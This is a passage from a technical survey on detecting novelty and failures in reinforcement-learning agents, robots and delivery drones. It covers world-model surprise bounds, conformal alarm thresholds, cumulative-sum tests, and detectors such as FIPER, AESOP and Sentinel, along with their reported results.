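Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes a prediction that the agent held beforehand. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities afterwards, $p$, and those before, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\Vert\,q]=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

The surprise is never negative, and it is zero when the agent's probabilities don't change. Suppose an agent turns a key and gives a 99% probability to the door being open. If a slightly blurred image then raises that probability to 99.9%, the surprise is about 0.007. If the image shows a closed door and the probability drops to 1%, the surprise is about 4.5. Randomness inflates this score too. An agent that watches a fair coin gets a surprise of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ at every toss, however many tosses it has seen.

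A designer normally has to choose how much surprise should trigger an alarm. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) replaces that choice with a comparison inside the world model. It uses DreamerV2, which converts each camera image $x_t$ into a compact description $z_t$ and keeps a summary $h_t$ of what the agent has seen and done. The model assigns a probability to each possible description. The test compares four of these predictions, substituting a blank summary $h_0$ for $h_t$ in those made without the history.

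| Prediction | Uses the history | Uses the current image |
|---|---|---|
| $p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$ | Yes | Yes |
| $p(z_t\mid h_t)$ | Yes | No |
| $p(z_t\mid h_0,x_t)$ | No | Yes |
| $p(z_t\mid h_0)$ | No | No |

The situation counts as normal as long as

$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t|h_t)]\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t|h_0)]-\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)]$$

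The left side is the Bayesian surprise, meaning how much the current image changes what the model predicted from history alone. The right side measures how much the image helps a model that has no history. The two terms combine into a single average over the full prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z_t|h_t,x_t)}\left[\log\frac{p(z_t|h_0,x_t)}{p(z_t|h_0)}\right]$$

This is large when the image alone points to the same descriptions as image and history together.

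In a familiar world, a well-trained model predicts the next image accurately from history, so the surprise on the left side is small. The image is also easy to interpret without history, so the right side is large. With invented numbers, the surprise might be 0.5 and the right side $6-1=5$, so the inequality holds. After a change, the prediction from history is wrong, and the surprise might rise to 4. If the image also contains something the model cannot interpret, the image-only prediction moves away from the full one, and the right side might fall to $6-3=3$. The inequality then fails, and the detector raises an alarm. A negative right side always triggers an alarm, because the left side is never negative.

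The bound therefore spares the designer from choosing a threshold, which would require estimating how large future novelties will be. Danesh and Fern's method needs two such settings for its alarms, and Zollicoffer and colleagues changed them by several orders of magnitude from one game to another. But the bound depends on how well the model has learned, and early in training it flags everything as novel. It also gives the designer no obvious way to trade a few more false alarms for fewer missed changes. The mathematical guarantee is limited too, because KL divergence doesn't behave like an ordinary distance. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality can fail for that reason alone, even when nothing in the world has changed.

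They tested it in MiniGrid, a small grid world where an agent fetches a key and opens a door, in four Atari games, and on four simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite. They compared it with Danesh and Fern's method and with a pixel comparison, which measures the difference between the image the world model predicts and the one it reconstructs after receiving the real image. The AUC figures below are for each method's underlying score, which for the bound is the left side alone.

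| Change | World-model surprise | Pixel comparison | Danesh and Fern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: the key no longer opens the door | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| MiniGrid: movement commands work in reverse | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| MiniGrid: lava surrounds the goal | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Atari Freeway: cars become invisible | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Atari Boxing: one of the boxer's arms stops working | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
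| Control, Walker: slightly longer thighs | ≥ 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Control, Walker: slight noise in the observations | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Control, Quadruped: much stiffer joints | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The bound's most impressive result is its low false-positive rate, which never exceeded 0.01 in unchanged environments. Even after tuning, Danesh and Fern's method had a rate of 0.52 in MiniGrid and between 0.17 and 0.43 in the Atari games.

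Detection was also fast in most of the Atari games. The surprise score had the highest or joint-highest AUC for all 12 changes, and for nine of them the bound's average detection delay was less than one step. The bound took about 53 steps to detect the disabled arm and 46 to detect a gradual increase in gravity.

Results on the simulated robots were more mixed. Surprise had the highest AUC for 16 of the 24 changes, while Danesh and Fern's method did better with slight noise on all four robots. No method reliably detected stiffer joints in the Quadruped, and the bound took about 113 steps to react to the larger of the two changes. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage Danesh and Fern's method, which they designed for observations of 4 to 28 numbers, whereas these robots supplied camera images.

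The agent's habits can also cause alarms. In one MiniGrid test, the researchers disabled the goal and checked whether the detector reacted when the agent reached it. The bound was right only 49% of the time. It often reacted instead to the door seen from the far side, a view that was possible during training but that the agent had quickly learned to avoid. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised accuracy to 91%. A drone that always approaches a pad from the south could have the same problem, which a designer can prevent by recording approaches from other directions, even inefficient ones.

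Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relationship, at every stage of training, between the world model's surprise and how widely the policy spreads its probability over actions. An agent can apparently favor one action strongly even when its world no longer works as it did. This makes the policy's spread a doubtful signal of unfamiliarity, although it might seem simpler to monitor.

### Two simple statistics

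All these prediction methods require someone to train a model of the agent's world. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, tried to do without one. Their detector takes the last 10 values of each reading and computes just two numbers. One is the average. The other is the similarity between the latest value $x_w$ and the earlier ones in the window of length $w$:

$$k=s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right)$$

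The constants $s$ and $\sigma$ control the sensitivity. If an altimeter starts to read 2 metres too high, the average moves but the similarity soon returns to normal. If it instead jitters around the correct height, the average hardly changes and the similarity falls. An isolation forest scores each pair of numbers, giving high scores to pairs it can separate from the rest with few random splits. The detector then averages the scores over all readings.

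DEEDEE builds on an earlier detector, DEXTER, which computes 794 statistics for each window. Aljaafari and colleagues compared the two in 24 tests where the added noise at each moment depended on the noise just before, as when a sensor drifts. DEEDEE had the higher AUC in 16 tests and tied in one. It also beat Haider and colleagues' ensemble model in 23 of the tests. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the ensemble and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Both of DEEDEE's statistics contributed. In one CartPole test with light noise, its AUC was 0.80 with the average alone, 0.70 with the similarity alone and 0.90 with both.

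DEEDEE's advantage disappeared when Reacher's physics changed. With severe changes to the arm's motor commands or a strong outside force, the ensemble model reached 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE only 0.65 to 0.72. This fits the earlier point about actions, since DEEDEE uses only observations.

Its results on Pusher are also odd. Its AUC was about 0.85 for most disturbances, whether tiny or severe, but a detector that responds to a disturbance should do better when the disturbance is much larger. The disturbances always came later in the episode, so part of the score may reflect how the readings ordinarily change between the start and the end. Still, two statistics that take seconds to fit are worth trying first, and a heavier detector is hard to justify if it can't beat them on the designer's own data.

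### Matching the signal to the change

The choice of signal depends on where a change will be detectable. Some changes affect the readings directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions blurred cameras, heavier fog than the designers anticipated, and software that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Other changes, such as wear in a motor, leave each reading plausible and affect only the results of the agent's actions.

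| Change | Signal to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burning debris on the pad | Similarity to stored image embeddings | The drone still flies as predicted, but no stored scene looks like this one |
| A temperature reading in the wrong unit | Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours | The reading leaves its usual range at once |
| A compass that slowly drifts | Predictions many steps ahead, or a moving average | The error at each single step is tiny |
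| Weaker motors or a heavier parcel | Prediction error from a model that includes actions | The same command produces a different result |
| A van on a pad that was clear a moment ago | Bayesian surprise from a world model with memory | Vans are familiar, but the history predicted a clear pad |
| A new district with ordinary weather | Any comparison with nominal data | Every movement remains easy to predict |

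Prediction error misses the case in the last row. Mittag and colleagues note that an agent can move into unfamiliar territory while each individual step still goes as expected. For example, a drone over an unmapped neighbourhood may fly normally until it needs a landing pad. Comparison with nominal data has the opposite weakness and can miss the weak motors.

For the delivery drone, a sensible minimum would be an embedding score for the camera and an action-conditioned prediction error for the flight data. This pair could still miss delayed observations, which are hard to detect because each one is a genuine reading from a few moments earlier. The best of eight detectors that Mittag and colleagues tried on a simulated lunar lander had an AUC of only 0.70 for such delays. Neither score would detect concept drift, such as a yellow cross coming to mean that a pad is closed.

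## Setting the alarm threshold

The simplest way to choose the score at which a detector raises an alarm is to use a quantile. The designer collects the scores of ordinary observations, and the detector flags any new score higher than, say, 95% of them. About 5% of ordinary observations will then cause false alarms.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, a drone that checks 20 observations a second would have about one false alarm every second. To have only one per hour of flight, it could flag no more than 1 in 72,000 ordinary observations. The designer would then need scores from far more than 72,000 ordinary observations to set the threshold, because it would depend on the most extreme scores.

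False alarms also far outnumber real ones when anomalies are rare. Suppose 1 observation in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector flags 90% of the anomalies and 5% of everything else. In 100,000 observations, it flags 90 of the 100 anomalies and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary observations. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. Flagging every anomaly would raise the share only to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. *Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that a high proportion of false alarms diverts limited resources to needless follow-up. The drone, for example, could end up constantly calling a slow language model or a human operator.

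### Conformal calibration

A quantile from a small sample can be well off. Conformal calibration corrects for the size of the sample, so that the false-alarm rate has a provable bound. The designer sets aside $N$ nominal observations that played no part in building the detector, scores them and sorts the scores. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $r$-th smallest score, where

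$$r=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration scores and a 5% target, $r=100\times 0.95=95$. The drone raises an alarm if a new score exceeds the 95th smallest.

If the new observation is also nominal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 others, assuming no ties. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores.

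The $+1$ in the formula counts the new observation, and it matters when data are scarce. With 20 calibration scores and a 5% target, the rule selects the highest score, and the probability of a false alarm is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Without the $+1$, it would select the second highest, and the probability would be 2 in 21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses an uncorrected quantile and therefore treats its error level as approximate. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration scores and a 1% target at least 99, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores.

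The argument depends on exchangeability. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint probability distribution. Roughly, someone given the 100 scores in shuffled order should be unable to tell which one was new. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds that the scoring rule must stay fixed and not adapt to the calibration data.

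Both conditions are easy to break by accident. At 20 frames a second, 99 consecutive frames cover about five seconds of one flight. They resemble each other much more than they resemble frames from tomorrow's flight, so the calibration frames should come from separate flights. A designer might also calibrate an embedding score with images already in the drone's store of nominal data. Each image would then match itself and score zero, so the threshold would be zero and almost every new image would raise an alarm.

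Even when exchangeability holds, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. For a particular set of 99 scores, the false-alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points, and for a set of 999 by about 0.7 points. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) also warns that the guarantee doesn't apply to each subgroup. If four-fifths of a drone's observations come from daylight, false-alarm rates of 1% by day and 21% at night still average 5%.

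The guarantee doesn't cover missed novelties. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the 5% bound while flagging only 5% of novelties.

The guarantee also fails if nominal conditions drift. If the designer calibrates in summer, fallen leaves on the pad may raise ordinary scores in autumn, and the false-alarm rate will rise with them. A designer can check for this by giving each new score a p-value, which is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high, all divided by $N+1$. On ordinary flights, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 0, exchangeability has failed and the threshold needs recalibrating.

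### From single observations to whole flights

A one-minute landing contains 1,200 observations, so a 5% bound on the chance of a false alarm at each observation allows an average of 60 false alarms per landing. If a drone abandons its landing at the first alarm, its designer needs to bound the chance of any false alarm during the whole landing.

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) bounded the false alarm rate per attempt for robot arms by ranking whole attempts. They applied the ranking rule to the highest score from each of 50 successful attempts, which put the threshold at the 49th smallest. If attempts are exchangeable, a new successful attempt then has at most a 5% chance of causing any alarm. For a drone that lands 20 times a day, a 5% chance would mean about one needless diversion a day. This bound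 requires more data, since 99 calibration scores now take 99 landings. But it holds however closely the observations within a landing resemble each other, because only the landings have to be exchangeable.

A constant threshold works poorly when normal scores vary during an episode, a problem that *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) raises for robot arms. Suppose a drone's normal score averages 2 at 30 metres and 6 near the ground, where the propellers stir up dust. A constant threshold would have to be high enough, perhaps 7.5, to avoid false alarms from the dust. It would then miss a score of 5 at 30 metres, even though that is far above normal at that height.

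A time-varying threshold follows the usual course of the scores. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built one for robot arms from successful attempts. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Compute the average score at each moment of a nominal episode.
2. For each calibration episode, find the largest amount by which its score ever exceeds that average.
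3. Apply the ranking rule to these largest excesses to get a margin.
4. Add the margin to the average at each moment.

With a margin of 1.5, the drone's threshold would be 3.5 at 30 metres and 7.5 near the ground. The bound still applies to the whole episode, because step 2 uses each episode's largest excess. To keep the guarantee exact, the designer should compute the averages and the margin from separate episodes.

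A drawback of this threshold is that it changes with elapsed time, regardless of the drone's altitude. If a drone descends faster than usual, it reaches the dust while the threshold is still low and triggers a false alarm. Lee and Har kept a constant threshold because unfamiliar conditions can change how quickly a robot works. The guarantee can also be harder to establish for a time-varying threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) has one for its constant conformal threshold but not for its time-varying one. A drone designer could avoid the timing problem by making the threshold depend on altitude.

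### Adding up small departures

A threshold on single scores can miss a small change that persists. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the departures together. Mittag and colleagues give the formula as

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

where $e_t$ is the latest score, $\nu$ is the nominal average, and $k$ is a slack term, the amount by which a score can exceed the average without adding to the total. The maximum keeps the total from going below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit against a later fault.

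Suppose the nominal average is 2 and the slack is 0.5, so each score adds its excess over 2.5. A motor starts to fail at the second observation.

| Observation | Score | Score minus 2.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | +0.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.9 | +1.4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | +1.1 | 4.6 |

An alarm threshold of 4 on the total triggers the alarm at the fifth observation, while a threshold of 5 on single scores would never have triggered it.

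Lowering the threshold for the total to 2 would bring the alarm forward to the third observation, but would also cause more false alarms. A brief gust with scores of 4.0 and 3.8 takes the total to 2.8, which passes 2 but not 4. The test is also poor at catching isolated events. A single score of 6 brings the total only to 3.5, so a threshold of 4 misses it.

The slack determines how small a change the test can detect. If worn motors raise the average score to 3.5, the total grows by about 1 per observation. If they raise it only to 2.4, the total tends to shrink back to zero, and an alarm may take a very long time. A common choice for the slack is half the smallest shift worth detecting.

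In Mittag and colleagues' tests on a simulated lunar lander, the cumulative sum took an average of 145.5 steps to react, out of a possible 334. Its average AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing, and it wasn't the best detector even for gradual drift, which should have suited it. Its total also tended to rise in episodes with no fault, probably because it accumulated ordinary changes during the landing. A nominal average that varied with time might have helped.

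The same tests show how much delay a cautious threshold can cause. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model had the best average AUC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but its threshold was the highest score in held-out clean data, and its average delay was 272 steps. When the fault exaggerated every movement of the lander, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.93 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm. A detector that used rolling statistics had a slightly lower AUC, 0.90, but took 27 steps, so a designer who compared only AUCs would have chosen the slower detector.

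### Why tuning requires a guess about novelties

A designer can set a false-alarm rate using only nominal scores, but needs scores from novelties to know how many novelties the detector will miss at that rate. In the earlier example of 100,000 observations with 100 anomalies, a higher threshold might cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% and the detection rate from 90% to 70%. The drone would then raise 3,996 fewer false alarms but miss 20 more anomalies. The higher threshold is better unless one missed anomaly is worse than about 200 false alarms. The designer may be able to estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the detection rates depend on which novelties the drone will meet.

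Mittag and colleagues could set a threshold to catch 95% of anomalous moments only because they had injected the faults themselves and could see the resulting scores. When they slightly exaggerated the lander's movements, that threshold also flagged 70% of clean moments. For the most severe version of the same fault, the corresponding threshold flagged 17%. A designer who correctly predicts the kind of fault therefore still has to guess its severity.

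Setting the slack in a cumulative sum requires a similar guess about the size of the change. Methods without a threshold, such as Zollicoffer and colleagues' world-model bound, don't require this guess.

### Thresholds under deployment shift

Conformal thresholds are least certain to work when conditions differ from those at calibration, which is when a novelty detector is needed. Xu and colleagues tested this with robot arms that folded towels and cleaned up spills. They calibrated in ordinary conditions, then crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual towel with a green one. Some detectors then flagged nearly every successful attempt, though Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these attempts were slow and jerky enough to deserve an alarm. In simulation, however, thresholds set in ordinary conditions still worked after the camera moved up by 10 centimetres.

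Calibrating with successful attempts from the new setting helped on the real robots. That is a reasonable remedy for a planned change, such as a new warehouse, but nobody can collect them for an unforeseen situation.

A detector can also rank attempts well and still have a bad threshold. Lee and Har applied existing thresholds, unchanged, to 12 sets of altered tasks and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone. Guessing gives 0.5. In one set, where they changed the appearance of objects, a detector based on the spread of the robot's possible actions ranked attempts well, with an AUC of 0.848, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.537. Their own detector did best overall, with an average AUC of 0.866 and an average balanced accuracy of 0.760.

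*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Because these robots regularly get unfamiliar tasks that they can perform, the researchers trained a small network on both successful and failed attempts to estimate the risk of failure from the model's internal features. One version adds a value between 0 and 1 to its score at each step. Unlike a cumulative-sum test, it never subtracts, so the score rises even during successful attempts and the threshold has to rise too.

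Researchers calibrated time-varying thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on withheld tasks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the target in two of five benchmarks and exceeded it in the other three. None of the competing methods met the target in every benchmark either. The scores also became less useful for telling failures from successes. On a real robot with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, the AUC was 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on withheld ones. Recalibration alone couldn't fix that, because no threshold can separate failures from successes that have similar scores.

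Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare SAFE for such shifts with contrast sets, which are altered versions of familiar situations. They added distracting objects or clutter to scenes, reworded instructions, and ran the robot again to see whether it succeeded. They used these runs to train the failure detector, calibrate its threshold, or both. The tests included stronger changes, such as new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

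The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. Each score is an average over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%. The column headings name the robot's model.

| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
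| Contrast sets in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Contrast sets in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Contrast sets improved the average in every column, and most of the gain came from training. But for π0 on the real robot, a rule that always predicts failure had a higher F1 score than every detector. The rule's score implies that the robot failed in about 58% of those attempts, and F1 doesn't count successful attempts that a detector correctly leaves alone. The rule would be useless in practice because it would stop every attempt, so F1 is a weak measure of progress here.

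Averages that include targets as high as 90% are also of little use for judging a detector on a robot that must rarely interrupt its work. With a 10% target, F1 for π0 on the real robot was 0.17 with SAFE, 0.30 with SAFECAST and 0.45 with contrast sets in training only. Adding altered runs to the calibration set probably raised the threshold, because successful but unusual runs tend to have high scores. A higher threshold prevents some false alarms but causes more missed failures.

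The real-robot calibration sets were also small. The π0 set had 14 ordinary successes, fewer than the minimum of 19 that the ranking rule needs for a 5% target. Contrast sets added 9 more, but Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that altered runs don't restore the formal guarantee, because the conditions a robot meets may still differ from those its designers created.

More variety in the contrast sets didn't reliably help either. In simulation, sets that also included new lighting, table textures and unusual phrasings generally did worse than sets with only distracting objects and simple rewordings, although they improved the ranking of π0's attempts. A drone designer who records landings beside posters, puddles and snow should therefore check each addition on separate flights before relying on it.

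## Judging whether an unfamiliar situation threatens the task

In one test in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, a robot arm had to push two blocks into boxes of matching colours. It succeeded in 89% of ordinary attempts, and in 57% of attempts after the researchers changed the size of the blocks and moved the boxes. A novelty detector that stopped every altered attempt would interrupt more successes than failures, and would miss the 11% of ordinary attempts that failed.

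To decide whether to raise an alarm, a system needs evidence about the task as well as signs that the situation is unfamiliar. Engineers have looked for this evidence in how much a policy's proposed actions vary, in a language model's general knowledge of hazards, in a robot's visible progress, and in simulations of what might happen next.

### FIPER: unfamiliar observations and undecided actions

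The paper's method, FIPER, monitors robots that learned by imitating human demonstrations. Their policies are generative, so the same camera image can lead to different movements, sampled at random from a learned distribution. Each sample is a chunk, a plan for the next 8 or 16 movements. The robot carries out the first 4 or 8 and then samples again.

FIPER computes two scores each time the robot replans. One, the observation score, applies random network distillation to the embedding that the policy computes from the camera images. The policy learned this embedding together with its movements, so the embedding tends to leave out details that don't affect those movements. For example, a change of wallpaper may barely affect the score. The detector worked significantly better on these embeddings than on raw images.

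The other score, action-chunk entropy, measures how undecided the policy is:

1. The policy generates between 30 and 256 chunks from the same observation.
2. For each future moment in the chunk, FIPER works out where each sample would put the robot's gripper, and divides that region of space into small cells.
3. It counts the fraction $p_{i,c}$ of samples for moment $i$ that fall in cell $c$.
4. It computes the entropy for each moment and adds the results over all $H$ moments.

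$$s=\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\left(-\sum_c p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}\right)$$

Entropy measures the policy's uncertainty better than variance when a task has several good solutions, although variance is simpler to compute. Suppose a robot can reach around a mug on either side, and half of its samples put the gripper 10 cm to the left while half put it 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm² even though the robot has two clear plans, but the entropy is only 1 bit. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, each 1 cm wide, the variance drops to about 5 cm², but the entropy rises to 3 bits because the samples no longer cluster around any particular plan.

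Entropy can also mislead, since eight equally good ways to hold a mug would give the same 3 bits. FIPER sets its threshold from successful attempts, which should contain the same variety, so it wouldn't raise an alarm at every mug. But that variety would make the threshold higher, which the paper acknowledges can hide real failures.

FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window, because robots often recover from a brief oddity but not from a long series of them. It raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time, since a high total on one score alone is often harmless. A slightly larger block looks unfamiliar even if the robot can push it, and a robot's actions can be uncertain in a familiar scene because its human teachers did the task in different ways. When either score could trigger the alarm, with the same type of threshold, FIPER caught every failure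 but also flagged 95% of successful attempts. Requiring both caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks. They varied block sizes and target positions for sorting and stacking, the shape of a T-shaped object the robot had to push into place, the position and twist of a rope, and the starting position of a chair. Accuracy in the table is balanced accuracy, and detection time is the fraction of the task's time limit that passed before a correct alarm.

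| Task | Test attempts | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 0.96 | 0.27 |
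| Average | | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The best of the four competing methods had an average accuracy of 0.69 and a detection time of 0.35. But FIPER's figures come from a threshold that the conformal false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. With a covered threshold, FIPER flagged 16% of successes instead of 35%, but it caught only 72% of failures instead of 91%, and its detection time rose from 0.30 to 0.47. The 16% is still well above the target false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, because the guarantee applies only to ordinary conditions and many of the test attempts took place in altered ones.

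The benefit of combining the scores is also less certain than the averages suggest. The action score alone had an average accuracy of 0.74. Adding the observation score improved accuracy by at most 0.01 in the three simulated tasks. Nearly all of the gain came from the chair task, where accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96, and the rope task, where it rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Those two tasks had only 40 attempts between them.

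Waiting for both signals can delay an alarm. In the rope task, a twisted rope looks ordinary at first and springs back only after the robot has put down one end. The action score alone detected every failure after 13% of the time limit, whereas FIPER, which requires both signals, took 33%.

A more serious problem is that FIPER can miss a failure when the policy is confidently wrong. Suppose a drone with a generative landing policy approaches a pad covered in burning debris. The observation score may be very high, but if the policy can still locate the pad, all its samples will lead straight down to it. The entropy then stays low, and FIPER raises no alarm because it requires both signals to be high. It also raises no alarm when the policy is undecided in a familiar scene. For cases where a failure could hurt someone, the paper suggests letting either signal trigger the alarm and using a more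 conservative threshold. That version caught 93% of failures but also flagged 57% of successes.

### AESOP: asking a language model about the hazard

A landing policy lacks the knowledge needed to recognise that fire is dangerous. AESOP, the two-stage drone system that Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets this knowledge from a large language model it queries after an alarm.

In the version flown on a real drone, an object detector lists the objects in the camera's view and where they are, such as a tyre on the ground. A small language model turns the list into an embedding, which the fast stage compares with stored ones. On the drone's onboard computer, listing the objects took 0.025 seconds and computing the embedding 0.028 seconds, so the whole system could comfortably run about 10 times a second.

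Describing a scene in words before comparing it also removes some harmless novelty. In a driving simulator, a detector that used image embeddings flagged 5% of nominal images, but 57% when the stored images came only from other routes, because the new streets looked slightly different though nothing important had changed. These differences didn't affect the detector that used descriptions.

Sinha and colleagues tested the language model's judgement on written air taxi scenarios that each contained something unusual. A plane on a known flight path was harmless, for example, but a fighter jet was not. In the versions marked "with reasoning", the model assessed each item in the scene before deciding.

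| Model | Hazards recognised | Harmless anomalies treated as hazards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | 89% | 10% | 90% |

These results show that a general-purpose model could separate most hazards from harmless oddities without any training on the task. But the scenarios were presented as text, so they tested reasoning and not perception. If an object detector misses smoke, the language model can't take it into account.

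### Keeping every fallback within reach

While the language model is working, a drone at full speed could fly past the last point at which it can still turn towards a field. AESOP's planner prevents this by repeatedly planning several courses at once. One is the ordinary course to the pad, numbered 0. The others each lead to a fallback region, such as a field or a car park, where the drone can remain safely. The planner makes the ordinary course as good as it can, subject to these conditions:

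$$x^{i}_{t+T+1}\in\mathcal X^i_R,\qquad u^i_t=u^0_t,\qquad u^i_{t:t+K}=u^j_{t:t+K}\quad\text{for all fallbacks } i,j$$

Here $x$ is the drone's predicted state and $u$ is a command to its motors. The left condition requires course $i$ to reach its fallback region $\mathcal X^i_R$ by the end of the $T$-step planning period. The middle condition requires every course to begin with the same command, so the drone can move towards the pad without giving up its fallbacks. The last condition requires all the fallback courses to stay identical for $K$ steps, the longest the language model may take to answer. The drone therefore doesn't have to choose between the field and the car park until it has the answer.

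In the simulations, each step lasted 0.1 seconds, the planning period was 4 seconds, and the answer had to arrive within 1.5 seconds of an alarm. If the detector raises an alarm at 2.5 seconds, the answer must arrive by 4.0 seconds, and the drone will be in the chosen region by 6.6 seconds. The planner shortens the shared part of the courses to match the time remaining before the deadline. The drone slows down and descends while it waits.

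Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will respect its safety limits, always have at least one reachable fallback, and reach whichever fallback the language model selects. The proof assumes that the drone starts with a feasible plan, that its model of its own motion is accurate, and that the language model's answer arrives on time. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the selected region every time with AESOP. An earlier planner that ignored the language model's delay succeeded in 23%, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the language model selected the right region.

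The assumption about time is hard to meet. GPT-4 with reasoning, the most accurate model, took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer over the network, while the simulated limit was 1.5 seconds. The simulated drone, which averaged 2.5 metres per second, would travel 47 metres in that time. GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning, which the researchers used on the real drone, took 3.1 seconds but treated 28% of harmless anomalies as hazards. The real drone still made the right choices in the demonstrations. It diverted when another drone occupied its landing spot, hovered when the alternative was occupied too, and landed normally after an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered an alarm.

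AESOP set its alarm threshold with a simple quantile, whereas the later FIPER can use conformal calibration. The language models in the 2024 tests are now well out of date, so the 90% accuracy is a poor guide to how current models would perform. Waiting times have fallen in some set-ups. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, a vision-language model running on a local graphics card took 2.3 seconds to assess a robot arm from video. A designer still needs a reliable upper limit on the delay and a planner that can accommodate it.

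### Sentinel: consistency and progress

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which monitors a robot's actions for failures. One part detects erratic behaviour, and the other detects a lack of progress. An alarm from either part stops the robot.

The check for erratic behaviour relies on overlapping plans. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out 8, and then plans another 16. The last 8 movements of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. Comparing two individual plans would be unreliable, because one might happen to go left around an obstacle and the other right. Sentinel instead samples many plans each time and measures a statistical distance $\hat D$ between the two sets. With a new plan every $k$ steps, the score after $j$ comparisons is

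$$\eta=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\left(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\right)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the overlapping part of the old set and $\tilde\pi$ is the same part of the new one. The alarm threshold comes from the totals of successful attempts.

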